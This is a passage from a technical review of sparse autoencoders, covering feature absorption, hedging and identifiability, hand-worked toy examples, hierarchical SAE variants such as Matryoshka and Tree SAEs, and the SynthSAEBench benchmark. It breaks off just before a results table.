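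In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma-2-2b, the hedging degree was much higher at narrow widths, especially at 4,096 latents and below, and did not reach zero even at the largest width. BatchTopK SAEs had more hedging than L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty removes some mixing of positively correlated features. The layer and the L0 mattered much less than width. Llama-3.2-1b was a second model used for validation, but the charts are for layer 12 of Gemma, and the text describes trends without values.

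The decline with width is partly built into the measure. Adding 64 latents enlarges the narrowest SAE by half and the widest by only a thousandth. Even if each new latent affected the same number of old ones at every width, the average change would shrink as the SAE grew.

A measurement in the earlier write-up avoids this problem. Chanin and colleagues started with 64 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and added 64 at a time until there were 512. About 40–50% of the change in the existing latents lay in the space of the new ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size. This share also fell as the SAE grew, which supports the trend, but only up to 512 latents.

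Random directions are also a weak baseline. Language-model activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so old and new latents may both align with those directions even without hedging. Comparing the changes with 64 latents from a separately trained SAE would be a fairer test.

Chanin and colleagues also added a single latent to an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents, and it learned to fire on CSS stylesheets linked in HTML. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets. Because "rel" can also link other things, they think its feature is likely the parent of the stylesheet feature.

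The example fits hedging well, but an ordinary split could look the same. If the old latent represented an average of several kinds of link, giving stylesheets their own latent would also move that average away from stylesheets. Chanin and colleagues attribute any such change in the decoder to hedging. The change rules out absorption, but it doesn't show whether the language model has a separate "rel" feature that the narrower SAE had failed to isolate.

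## Identical activations from two different planted structures

A set of planted features with a parent and a set without one can produce exactly the same activations, so better training could not settle whether a model has a separate "rel" feature. The example below is a hand calculation, not a published experiment.

In structure A, the planted features are a parent $p$ ("animal") and four children $c_1$ to $c_4$ ("dog", "cat", "horse" and "bird"). Their five directions are perpendicular and have length one. Half of the inputs are blank. Each of the others contains the parent and exactly one child, both at strength 1, and the four children are equally likely.

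Structure B has no parent. It has four equally likely features $u_1$ to $u_4$, which never fire together and whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another. Each fires at strength $\sqrt{2}$, and half of the inputs are again blank. If $u_i = (p + c_i)/\sqrt{2}$, then every input that isn't blank is

$$x = p + c_i = \sqrt{2}\,u_i .$$

The similarity of 0.5 comes from the shared $p$, since $u_i \cdot u_j = (p \cdot p)/2$. The two structures therefore produce the same vectors equally often. L1, TopK and L0 objectives depend only on these vectors, so any given SAE has the same loss on both. Two training runs, one on each structure, would end with the same weights if they used the same random seed.

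### A family tree from either structure

Take a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ and no biases, and vary its width. These are the lowest errors it can reach:

| Width | What the latents write | Squared error per animal | Equally good groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average of all four animals | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | The averages of two groups | 0.50 | 7 |
| 3 | The average of one pair, and two single animals | 0.25 | 6 |
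| 4 | Four single animals | 0 | 1 |

The single latent points along the mean of the four vectors, $m = p + \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_i c_i$, which has a similarity of 0.894 to $p$. The four latents point along $u_1$ to $u_4$, with a similarity of 0.5 to one another and 0.79 to the single latent. With the 0.7 cutoff that Leask and colleagues used, the single latent would match all four, which would look like a general feature splitting into its subtypes. But the planted features are the same at every width, and in structure B none of them is a parent.

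The middle of the tree is even less reliable. Suppose the two-latent SAE groups dogs with cats and horses with birds. Each of its latents has a similarity of 0.91 to the single latent, 0.87 to the two animals it groups, and 0.58 to the other two. Matching therefore produces a tree with three levels, but another seed could pair dogs with horses and reach exactly the same error.

It could also group three animals and leave the fourth on its own. Tang and colleagues call this pattern absorption, and in their example one latent responds to Border Collies and another to the remaining dog breeds. They prove that in a hierarchy like structure A's, if one latent can respond to a whole family, an encoder can also give one member its own latent. In their theory, training can get stuck in such patterns, but here the three-and-one grouping is among the best solutions available to a two-latent SAE.

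Widening the SAE doesn't recover the parent. An L1 SAE with five latents has enough for $p$ and all four children, but that solution has an L1 penalty of 2 on each animal, while the four-way split has a penalty of 1.414 and activates one latent instead of two. The data lie on four rays from zero, and zero is also their geometric median, so by Dorrell's result no wider L1 SAE can improve on four latents.

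Whether the split counts as a success depends on which planted structure the SAE is scored against. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes the usual score, which counts a planted feature as recovered if its similarity to the best-matching decoder direction exceeds a set threshold. The four latents match structure B's features at 1.00 but structure A's parent and children at only 0.71. At the threshold of 0.95 that Tang and colleagues use, the SAE would recover every feature of B and none of A.

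### What the shared direction shows

All four animals have the same component, 1.118, along the direction of $m$, and blank inputs have none, so this direction detects animals perfectly under either structure. A researcher could also use it to describe the data compactly.

It doesn't establish that the parent is $p$. The four vectors span only four dimensions, and $p$ lies partly outside their span. The direction in the span closest to $p$ is $m$, so the single latent's similarity to $p$ reaches only 0.894.

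A third structure has $m$ as the parent, with children $c_i - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_j c_j$. These children are perpendicular to $m$ and have a cosine similarity of −1/3 with one another. Parent and child still add to $p + c_i$, so the activations are again the same. The single latent would match the parent perfectly in this structure and imperfectly in A, and in B it would be an average of unrelated features.

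Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its own computations use. The shared direction is a feature of the activations, but a model could produce these vectors whether it computes with that direction or with four separate animal features.

### Identifiability

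In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if enough data would determine its parameters. For SAEs, the word can mean either that independent training runs return nearly the same decoder directions and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents, or that the SAE recovers the true features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study the first and consider the second impossible to check without access to the true features. Agreement between runs is necessary for reliable recovery but doesn't guarantee it.

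They prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if both reconstruct the data well and meet three further conditions:

- Latents that fire on any two inputs, taken together, have nearly perpendicular directions.
- Latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In particular, two inputs must sometimes have any given latent in common and no other.
- The strengths of the active latents vary freely over some range.

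An SAE that learned structure A's features would violate the second condition, because any two inputs that share "dog" also share "animal". Fixed strengths violate the third condition. The four-way split meets the second condition, and it would also meet the third if each animal's whole vector varied in strength. The theorem would then be a reason to expect different runs to agree on the split, even if the experimenter had planted a parent whose strength always rose and fell with the child's.

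Their synthetic test does not include this situation. They drew 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and gave them independent strengths, so no feature was another's parent. The directions in separately trained TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.61 after matching. Allowing negative activations, penalising overlap between latents and using a more powerful encoder raised this to 0.999. On activations from the language model Pythia-160m, the same changes gave a similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary TopK SAE, so the improvement on planted data did not carry over even for the weaker kind of identifiability.

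Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders that share the same directions can still reconstruct the data equally well with different active latents. For example, a dictionary with all nine directions from A and B can represent a dog as $p$ plus $c_1$, or as $u_1$ alone. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related failure for features in superposition, in which the strongest planted feature no longer has the largest activation.

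Tang and colleagues show that an SAE with more latents than planted features can also reach zero error in their simplified loss even when none of its directions are right. Their remedy is *anchoring*, a penalty that pulls some latents towards directions known in advance. With 1,000 planted features in 768 dimensions, anchoring some of the features raised a TopK SAE's recovery of the others from 84.9% to 87.6%.

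Anchoring to $p$ would help an SAE find structure A, because it supplies the missing information. For real data, however, Tang and colleagues anchor to the average activation of each labelled class. The average of all inputs labelled "animal" is $m$ under both A and B, so anchoring a latent to it would create a parent-like latent whether or not the experimenter had planted a parent.

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* discusses an identifiability theorem that does not cover superposition, because it requires as many latents as dimensions. The review also points out that an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when their features violate the SAE's assumptions, so good reconstruction does not confirm those assumptions.

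### Assumptions built into each type of SAE

If the data allow several answers, the SAE's design helps determine which one it finds. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives each design's assumptions from the region of inputs on which a latent can fire. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from the others. In TopK SAEs, whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents, which makes the regions more flexible. But TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and that each needs the same number of latents.

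Hindupur and colleagues measured the effects of these assumptions. In a two-dimensional test, they planted some clusters of points far from zero and others closer in. ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a distant cluster perfectly, but their F1 score (which combines precision and recall) stayed below about 0.5 on a nearer cluster that no straight line could separate. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

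Neither the flat boundaries nor the angles can distinguish A from B. In both structures, one flat boundary separates all animals from blank inputs, another separates dogs from everything else, and the four animals differ in angle by 60 degrees. The choice of $k$ matters more, since $k = 1$ fits B and $k = 2$ allows both A's parent and child. The activations don't determine which value is right. With half the inputs blank, the true L0 is 1 in A and 0.5 in B, so it depends on the planted structure as well as the activations.

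Hindupur and colleagues limit their analysis to mutually exclusive concepts. That describes the four animals in B, but never a parent and its child.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds in a different assumption, that parents and children have perpendicular directions while siblings may overlap. Its MP-SAE chooses latents one at a time. It finds the latent that best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. On synthetic trees, the MP-SAE was the only SAE in the comparison that preserved the planted relations within and between levels.

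The assumption is reasonable for a hierarchy, but here it fits both structure A and the third structure, which have different parent directions. The one-at-a-time encoder doesn't necessarily find a parent either. If the dictionary contains $u_1$, $p$ and $c_1$, a dog matches $u_1$ best, at 1.41 compared with 1.00 for $p$ and for $c_1$. The encoder would choose $u_1$ first, which would leave nothing to explain.

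The overlap penalty that Nelson and colleagues use has the opposite effect. With $k = 2$, both A's five features and the four-way split can reconstruct every input perfectly. By their formula, the penalty is 0 for A's perpendicular directions and 0.75 for the split, so it would favour A even if the experimenter had planted B.

Methods can also treat concepts as points instead of directions, a distinction made in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). At fixed strengths, the four animals lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A method based on points could place one landmark at each corner and none at the centre, because the "animal" average lies there but no input does.

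### Independent strengths

The two structures are no longer equivalent if the parent and child vary in strength independently. Activations for dogs then spread over part of the plane containing $p$ and $c_1$ under A, but stay on a single ray under B however much $u_1$ varies. Under A, the planes for the four animals intersect along $p$, so its direction can be recovered from the data.

An SAE may still not use this evidence. Suppose both strengths are uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1.2. One latent per animal leaves an average squared error of only 0.013, less than 1% of the average squared length of the input. Under an L0 penalty, activating a second latent to remove this error raises the average loss if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.013. Under L1, the split has a lower loss than separate parent and child latents once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.023. Below that, the SAE can still converge to partial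 absorption. Researchers would have a better chance of finding the parent by checking whether the errors for different animals lie in planes that share a line.

The strengths might not vary independently in a real model. If "animal" and "dog" strengthen in proportion as the text becomes more clearly about a dog, the inputs remain on one ray. Even if the strengths do vary independently, an SAE may not find the planted directions. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* showed this with colours and shapes, though readers questioned whether the planted directions were the natural ones in the data.

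### The parent on its own

Inputs that contain only "animal" seem like stronger evidence. They add a fifth ray along $p$, and an SAE with five latents can use one to represent it. The other four latents still represent $u_1$ to $u_4$, and the "animal" latent is inactive whenever a specific animal is present. If the experimenter planted structure A, this is full absorption.

But a variant of B with a fifth feature along $p$ produces the same data. This feature means "unspecified animal" and never fires with the other four. Under this structure, the same SAE has recovered all five features perfectly, and its "animal" latent should not fire on dogs. At fixed strengths, the same result is therefore absorption in one structure and correct recovery in the other. The pattern in the weights counts as a fault only if separate evidence shows that "animal" is active on dogs.

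If $p$ both appears alone and varies independently within every animal's inputs, five exclusive features no longer explain the data. A shared component then describes the activations much better, but later layers might still not use it.

### How later layers read the activations

Suppose a later neuron should output 1 for any animal and 0 for a blank input. It could read the parent, with weights $p$, or add up the four children, with weights $\sum_i c_i$. Both work perfectly on the data. To tell them apart, a researcher has to give the neuron inputs that never occur under structure A:

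| Weights of the later neuron | Parent with a child | Parent alone | Child alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\sum_i c_i$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $0.8p + 0.2\sum_i c_i$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The third row gives the smallest weights that produce these activations. They point along $m$ and are a likely result of training. The first two sets of weights differ by $p - \sum_i c_i$, which is perpendicular to every input. Gradient updates are combinations of the neuron's inputs, so they can't change the weights' component in this direction, and weight decay, which is commonly used to shrink weights, would gradually remove it. A neuron trained on these inputs would then respond mostly to the parent, whichever structure the experimenter intended. Training it to respond more selectively would require inputs with other combinations of features.

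Interventions on real models can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing activations along a chosen direction can produce the expected behaviour by activating a dormant parallel pathway. If adding $p$ alone made a model write about animals, this might show what the model can do with $p$, but not what it normally does with it. Removing a component while the model processes ordinary inputs is a somewhat safer test, which Chanin and colleagues used on first-letter features in Gemma-2-2b.

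A similar point came up in the comments on Apollo Research's post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. One reader argued that it should be possible to find a compositional structure in activations without looking at later layers. The person who replied accepted this, but pointed out that the structure's presence doesn't mean the model uses it. Both agreed that the post contained no conclusive argument against studying activations alone.

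Looking at later layers may not settle whether to describe the model with one shared animal feature or a separate feature for each animal, either. A neuron that promotes "fur" could respond alike to dogs, cats and horses, while another that reads the same activations but promotes "barked" responds only to dogs. The first neuron would be a reason to use a shared feature, and the second a reason to use separate ones.

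## Training changes meant to keep parent features whole

If the training objective causes absorption, changing the objective should remove it, even with the same data. Researchers have tried this on planted features by restricting the SAE's weights, adding terms to the loss, and building a hierarchy into the SAE.

### Tied weights

The simplest change is to tie the encoder and decoder weights, so that each latent detects the same direction it writes. This makes full absorption impossible in an L1 SAE. An animal latent that writes only "animal" responds equally to "animal" with or without "dog", so no bias can switch it off only for dogs and leave the dog latent to write "animal".

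The tied SAEs in the four-feature and ten-feature toy models recovered the parent and the child. *Broken Latents* repeats the test with two children under one parent and more latents than features, and the tied SAE again learned the planted features.

Absorption isn't the only way to lower the penalty, though. A tied SAE can rotate two perpendicular latents together and still reconstruct both kinds of input. These L1 penalties, calculated by hand for latents without biases, compare the planted pair with a pair rotated by 45 degrees:

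| Tied latents | Animal alone | Animal with dog |
|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "dog" | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| "animal" minus "dog", and "animal" plus "dog" | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The rotated pair has the lower average penalty once more than about 41% of animals are dogs. One of its latents then fires on every animal and the other only on animals that aren't dogs. Training might still settle on the planted pair, because a small rotation raises the penalty. In the four-feature and ten-feature tests, only one animal in five was a dog, so neither test covered the harder case, above 41%.

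Tied weights also fail when the SAE has fewer latents than features, as in the toy model with 20 features and five latents. *Broken Latents* introduces that model to explain why tied JumpReLU SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b still showed what looked like absorption.

### A penalty on weak activations

*Broken Latents* proposes an extra loss for this shortage of latents. It treats a latent's weak activations as a mistake, such as those of the feature 7 latent when only the parent, feature 12, is active. It works in three steps:

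1. Track each latent's highest activation over the past 50 batches.
2. Set a threshold at 70% of that value.
3. Penalise the latent for any overlap with inputs on which it fires below the threshold.

The latent can avoid the penalty by becoming perpendicular to feature 12. Training runs for 150 million samples. The extra loss is absent for the first 50 million and is phased in over the next 50 million.

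With feature 12 as the parent, all five latents became clean. When the parent was feature 6, whose omission raises the reconstruction error the most, the latents for its children became clean, but no latent represented feature 6 itself. The same happened when the researchers squeezed the 20 features into 19 dimensions. They suspect that the extra loss stops the latent for feature 3, which matters less for reconstruction, from moving to feature 6.

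The method assumes that a latent's strongest activations show what it should represent. That works for a child's latent with some of the parent mixed in, but not for a parent's latent with some of the child mixed in. In the earlier example where most animals are dogs, the single hedged latent fires at 0.76 on an animal alone and at 1.41 on an animal with a dog, so the threshold would be 0.99. The extra loss would penalise the latent for firing on animals alone and push it towards "dog". *Broken Latents* acknowledges that a single-latent SAE would need the opposite treatment.

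The method hasn't worked well so far on language models, where weak and strong activations probably overlap. The researchers also aren't sure that the strongest group of activations always corresponds to the main feature. A weak but real instance of a feature can also fall below 70% of the maximum activation.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Two groups independently arrived at another idea and even gave it the same name. Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, train several nested SAEs at once. The latents have a fixed order. The smallest SAE uses only the first few, and each larger one adds more. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors:

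$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes. An L1 version adds a penalty at each size, and a TopK version usually needs an extra term to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive.

Consider an SAE with sizes 1 and 2, in which the animal latent comes first. For an input with an animal and a dog, the values are:

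| | Planted features | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, first latent only | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty, both sizes added | 3.00 | 1.41 |

The absorbed animal latent doesn't fire on dogs, so the smaller SAE reconstructs nothing for them. Full absorption now lowers the loss only if the L1 coefficient is above about 0.63, roughly 20,000 times the value in the main animal-and-dog experiment.

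Bussmann and colleagues tested this on a planted tree of features. Each feature is either on or off and has its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. The root is always on and doesn't count as a feature. A feature can fire only if its parent does, with a probability set separately for each link in the tree. On average, 1.23 features are active per input. They trained both SAEs, each with 20 latents, on 8 million inputs. For the Matryoshka SAE, they drew ten sizes at random for each batch and always included the full SAE.

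In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, they kept firing, and each decoder direction matched its planted feature with only slight mixing. This supports the diagnosis, since the data were the same. But the listed settings for the Matryoshka SAE also include a controller that adjusts the penalty to reach the true L0, which nobody would know for a real model, so the nested loss may not have been the only difference.

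Nabeshima's earlier version used a 30-dimensional space and let feature strengths vary slightly around 1. The Matryoshka SAE found the planted features on most runs. On the other runs, one latent usually got stuck in the wrong place.

The improvement carried over to Gemma-2-2b, where Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents. In their first-letter task, absorption means that the main latent for a letter fails to activate on a word starting with that letter and a more specific latent activates instead. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. Meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK, which suggests that the Matryoshka SAE had fewer composed latents.

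Despite these gains, the Matryoshka SAE was slightly less accurate, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations compared with 72% for BatchTopK. This drop is expected under the diagnosis, because absorption improves reconstruction and an SAE that avoids it loses that improvement. Training the nested SAEs was also about 50% slower.

Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other SAE types at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0 in a language model trained only on chess, where the researchers could check latents against known board features. Their advantage may therefore depend on how much hierarchy the features have.

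### When the child comes first

The argument for Matryoshka SAEs depends on the parent's latent coming before the child's. A commenter on Nabeshima's post pointed out that nothing guarantees this order. In the commenter's example, a parent of strength 2 fires on 30% of inputs and a child of strength 10 fires on half of those. Leaving out the child would add far more reconstruction error than leaving out the parent, so a small inner SAE should learn the child first.

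A calculation with the second-moment matrix gives the same result. The best single latent contains 0.21 units of the parent per unit of the child, almost exactly the ratio in which they occur together. The first latent therefore represents "parent and child", and a later parent latent need not fire when the first one does. Under the nested loss, the earliest latents learn the features that reduce error most, whether or not those features are parents.

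### Inner SAEs are narrow SAEs

Even when the parent comes first, its latent picks up some of the child because the inner SAE has too few latents for both. Nabeshima's results showed signs of this hedging. Parent latents fired slightly more strongly when a child was present, and their decoders included a little of each child.

The same commenter isolated the problem in a toy model with one parent, which fired on 30% of inputs, and two children that never fired together. Each child fired on 40% of the inputs where the parent fired, and all three directions were perpendicular with strength 1. The Matryoshka SAE had sizes 1 and 3, so the first latent could have represented the parent and the other two the children. Instead, the first latent combined the parent with both children, and each child's latent included a negative amount of the other child. An ordinary SAE with a single latent learned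 the same mixture as the first latent. By hand calculation, the mixture should contain about 0.43 units of each child per unit of the parent.

The negative amounts correct an error that the parent's latent introduces. When the first child is present, the parent's latent also writes some of the second child, which is absent. The first child's latent can subtract that part. Nabeshima had suggested this explanation and checked that random sampling of sizes wasn't the cause, since the same slight mixing remained when every batch included every possible size.

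Nabeshima also questioned whether the mixture is wrong. The inputs that contain the parent form three clusters, one for each child and one for the parent alone. A latent that represents "one of these three clusters" would reasonably point towards their average, which includes some of each child. Nabeshima said there was no good answer yet to how an SAE should behave here. The objection is reasonable to a degree, because the average describes the activations well. But an experimenter who planted a separate parent direction still can't recover that direction from the latent, and steering with the latent would add some of both children.

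### Reweighting the levels

Chanin and colleagues accept that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but argue that they do so at the cost of more hedging. They propose giving each size $m$ its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \big( \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m \big)$$

$S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents. Absorption and hedging change the child component of the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so the right weight might make their effects cancel.

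Their toy model has a parent that fires on 25% of inputs and three children, each of which fires on 15% of the inputs where the parent fires. The SAE has four latents. The first latent alone forms the inner SAE, whose loss has weight $\beta$, and the full SAE's loss has weight 1. With $\beta = 0$, an ordinary SAE, the parent's latent showed absorption. When only the inner loss trained the first latent, equivalent to an infinite $\beta$, that latent showed hedging. At $\beta = 0.25$, all four latents were nearly correct. The researchers started every SAE at the correct solution, so the experiment shows which weights keep an SAE there but not whether training would reach it from another starting point.

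The idea of cancellation covers only the encoder. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder clean, so it can't cancel the child component that hedging adds there. A rough hand calculation suggests that a lower $\beta$ simply makes this component smaller. Suppose the parent's latent always fires at 1 when the parent is present, and the child's latent corrects any error when the child is present too. If the child appears in a share $q$ of the parent's inputs, the best amount of the child in the parent's decoder is

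$$\varepsilon = \frac{\beta q}{1 + \beta - q} .$$

For $q = 0.15$, this gives 0.15 when $\beta$ is infinite, 0.08 when $\beta = 1$ (a standard Matryoshka SAE), and 0.03 when $\beta = 0.25$.

By the same formula, a single weight can't suit every child. Chanin and colleagues changed the children's shares to 2%, 20% and 50% and got the best overall result at $\beta = 0.17$. The calculated amounts at that weight are 0.003, 0.04 and 0.13. In the trained SAE, the parent's latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and showed slight absorption for the rarest. The researchers suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but leave this to future work.

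Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b with five nested sizes, from 128 to 32,768 latents. They weighted the loss for each size at a fixed multiple of the weight for the next larger size, and trained ten SAEs per multiple. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest size a weight of 0.32, beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on tests of feature splitting, detecting a concept with few latents, and removing one concept without affecting others. Absorption also remained low. Higher multiples did better on another test of concept removal, and Chanin and colleagues couldn't explain why the two removal tests differed.

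Bussmann and colleagues had also tried reweighting, but weighted each level by the number of latents it adds and got worse results for absorption. With their usual five levels, this would give the smallest SAE only a seventeenth of the largest one's weight, so the two findings are compatible. They also tried stopping the larger SAEs from influencing the latents of the smaller ones, much like the infinite $\beta$ in the toy model. This reduced absorption at low L0 but made the latents worse at detecting and separating concepts, as more hedging would.

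### Building in a tree

Matryoshka SAEs order their latents but don't record which latent is whose parent. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, add this information. They arrange the latents in levels and assign each one either to a parent on an earlier level or to an imaginary root that is always on. A latent can fire only if its parent fires:

$$f_i^* = \begin{cases} f_i & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}(i)} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

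The Tree SAE prevents a child's latent from firing when its assigned parent's latent is inactive, which rules out absorption between the two. A dog latent attached to the root could still absorb "animal", so the Tree SAE also uses a nested reconstruction loss.

Assigning children in advance would leave some of them under parents that rarely fire. Cao and colleagues therefore reassign child latents during training if they haven't fired for 10 million tokens, moving them to parents whose inputs still have a large total error. In a test with four levels, this step reduced the share of dead latents on one level from 8% to almost none.

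They evaluated the design on GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both beat an ordinary TopK SAE. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations more accurately than either of the other two.

The MP-SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* had the best reconstruction in the comparison but did worse than TopK on absorption and splitting. It had beaten other SAEs, including Matryoshka, on synthetic trees, but those trees were built to match its assumptions. The first-letter task instead tests whether a general latent keeps firing when a more specific one is available, and an encoder that takes the best match first doesn't ensure this.

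Cao and colleagues also show why co-firing isn't enough to identify a parent. In one Tree SAE, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear classifier to detect when the child fires, and the parent's and child's decoder directions must both be among the five most similar to the classifier's direction. Tree SAEs had more pairs that met both conditions than the other types of SAE.

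That result is hard to interpret as a discovery about GPT-2 small. The gate guarantees that assigned children fire only with their parents. Cao and colleagues also argue mathematically that the gate and the nested loss together push the parent's decoder towards the child's concept, which is what the second condition measures. A high score therefore shows that training worked as designed, but a model with little hierarchy might also score highly.

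### Finding a hierarchy or imposing one

The four animals, whose activations are identical with and without a planted parent, illustrate this concern. Suppose the experimenter plants no parent, only four features that never fire together, and trains a Matryoshka SAE with sizes 1 and 5. If the first latent fires on all four animals, the inner squared error is 0.75 per animal. If it represents just one of them, as a correct recovery would require, the error is 1.50. With the L1 penalty included, the shared latent has the lower loss for any coefficient below about 0.56, so the SAE would learn an "animal" parent even though none was planted.

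Tying the weights would also make an SAE avoid splitting the parent, even when the split was the right answer. The four planted directions have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5, so an input along one of them also activates the latents for the other three at half strength. With unit-length tied weights, no bias term can remove this overlap without making the correct latent fire too weakly. Five mutually perpendicular latents, one for the parent and four for the children, reconstruct every input perfectly.

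Independent features make a fairer control, because their activations differ from those of a hierarchy. Tied SAEs have already passed this test, even with spare latents. Matryoshka SAEs haven't been tested this way, because their toy models, including the reweighted one, all contain a planted tree, but they may well pass too. A calculation like the one for $\varepsilon$, but with a decoder bias, suggests that two independent features wouldn't mix, although the SAE would still put the more important one first.

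A Tree SAE could have more difficulty if training assigned one independent feature as the child of another, because the child's latent would miss the child feature whenever the supposed parent was absent. As long as the latent fired on some inputs, it wouldn't count as dead, so the reallocation step wouldn't move it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some assigned pairs still fail their second condition.

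Another useful check would be whether the same parent features appear across training runs. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the nested loss doesn't guarantee the same important features across runs or sparsity levels. A parent that appears with only some random seeds is weak evidence of a hierarchy in the model. A parent that appears with every seed could still come from the loss, so researchers should also run the same training on planted features with matching firing rates but no parent–child links.

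## A benchmark with 16,384 planted features

Most of the planted hierarchies so far have had between four and 20 features. A language model probably has many thousands, so a sceptic could blame absorption and hedging on the small scale of the tests. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with superposition, correlation and hierarchy all present. They also wanted a less noisy way to compare SAEs, because scores on language models vary too much between runs to reveal small improvements.

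### How the benchmark makes an input

The planted directions are fixed from the start. They are random vectors of length one, which an optimiser pushes slightly apart for 100 steps. Each input then takes four steps:

1. Draw a normally distributed number $g_i$ for every feature, with slight correlations between features. Feature $i$ fires if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the feature fires at its chosen rate.
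2. Draw a strength for each firing feature.
3. Work down the trees from the roots. Switch off any child whose parent is off. If several siblings are on, keep one at random. Multiply the surviving child's strength by its parent's strength relative to the parent's average.
4. Add up the directions of the active features, multiplied by their strengths, and add a constant vector.

The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has these settings:

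| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Firing rates | From 40% for the most frequent feature to 0.05% for the rarest |
| Average strength | From 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest |
| Trees | 128, with four children per parent and three levels below the root |
| Features in trees | 10,880 |
| Features outside trees | 5,504 |
| True L0 | About 34 |
| Recommended SAE | 4,096 latents, trained on 200 million inputs |

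The SAE is deliberately too narrow, because SAEs on language models are probably too narrow as well. A feature's direction has an average similarity of about 0.15 to its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

Step 3 turns off many children, so the benchmark raises their firing rates in step 1 to compensate. By hand calculation, this has a side effect: most parents almost never fire alone. About nine in ten active roots have an active child, as do nearly all active features on the next two levels. (The same calculation gives an L0 of 34, so it probably describes the data correctly.)

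This is very close to the four-animal example, in which the parent always fired with exactly one child and nobody could tell from the activations whether the experimenter had planted a parent. Here the firing strengths provide some evidence, because the ratio of child to parent varies from input to input. But a single latent that reconstructed both in a fixed ratio would miss less than 1% of their combined squared length, and it would still count as a mistake in the benchmark's scores.

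### Two scores

The first score measures directions. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each latent with a different planted feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the result:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of planted features, $w_j$ is the unit-length decoder direction of latent $j$, and $d_i$ is the direction of planted feature $i$. An MCC of 1 means every latent points along its own planted feature. Random directions would score roughly 0.15, because one of the 16,384 features usually lies near any given direction.

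The second score measures firing. It compares each latent with the planted feature closest to its decoder direction. *Precision* is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active, and *recall* is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them, and the benchmark averages it over latents:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

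The fully absorbed pair from the first animal-and-dog experiment would score fairly well on both metrics. Its MCC would be 0.85. Its animal latent misses one animal in five, so it would have a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. But in SynthSAEBench-16k, most parents nearly always have a child, so a fully absorbed parent latent would hardly ever fire, and its F1 would be close to zero.

### Reconstruction and recovery

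Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. The benchmark's documentation, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, gives exact results for two of these values:

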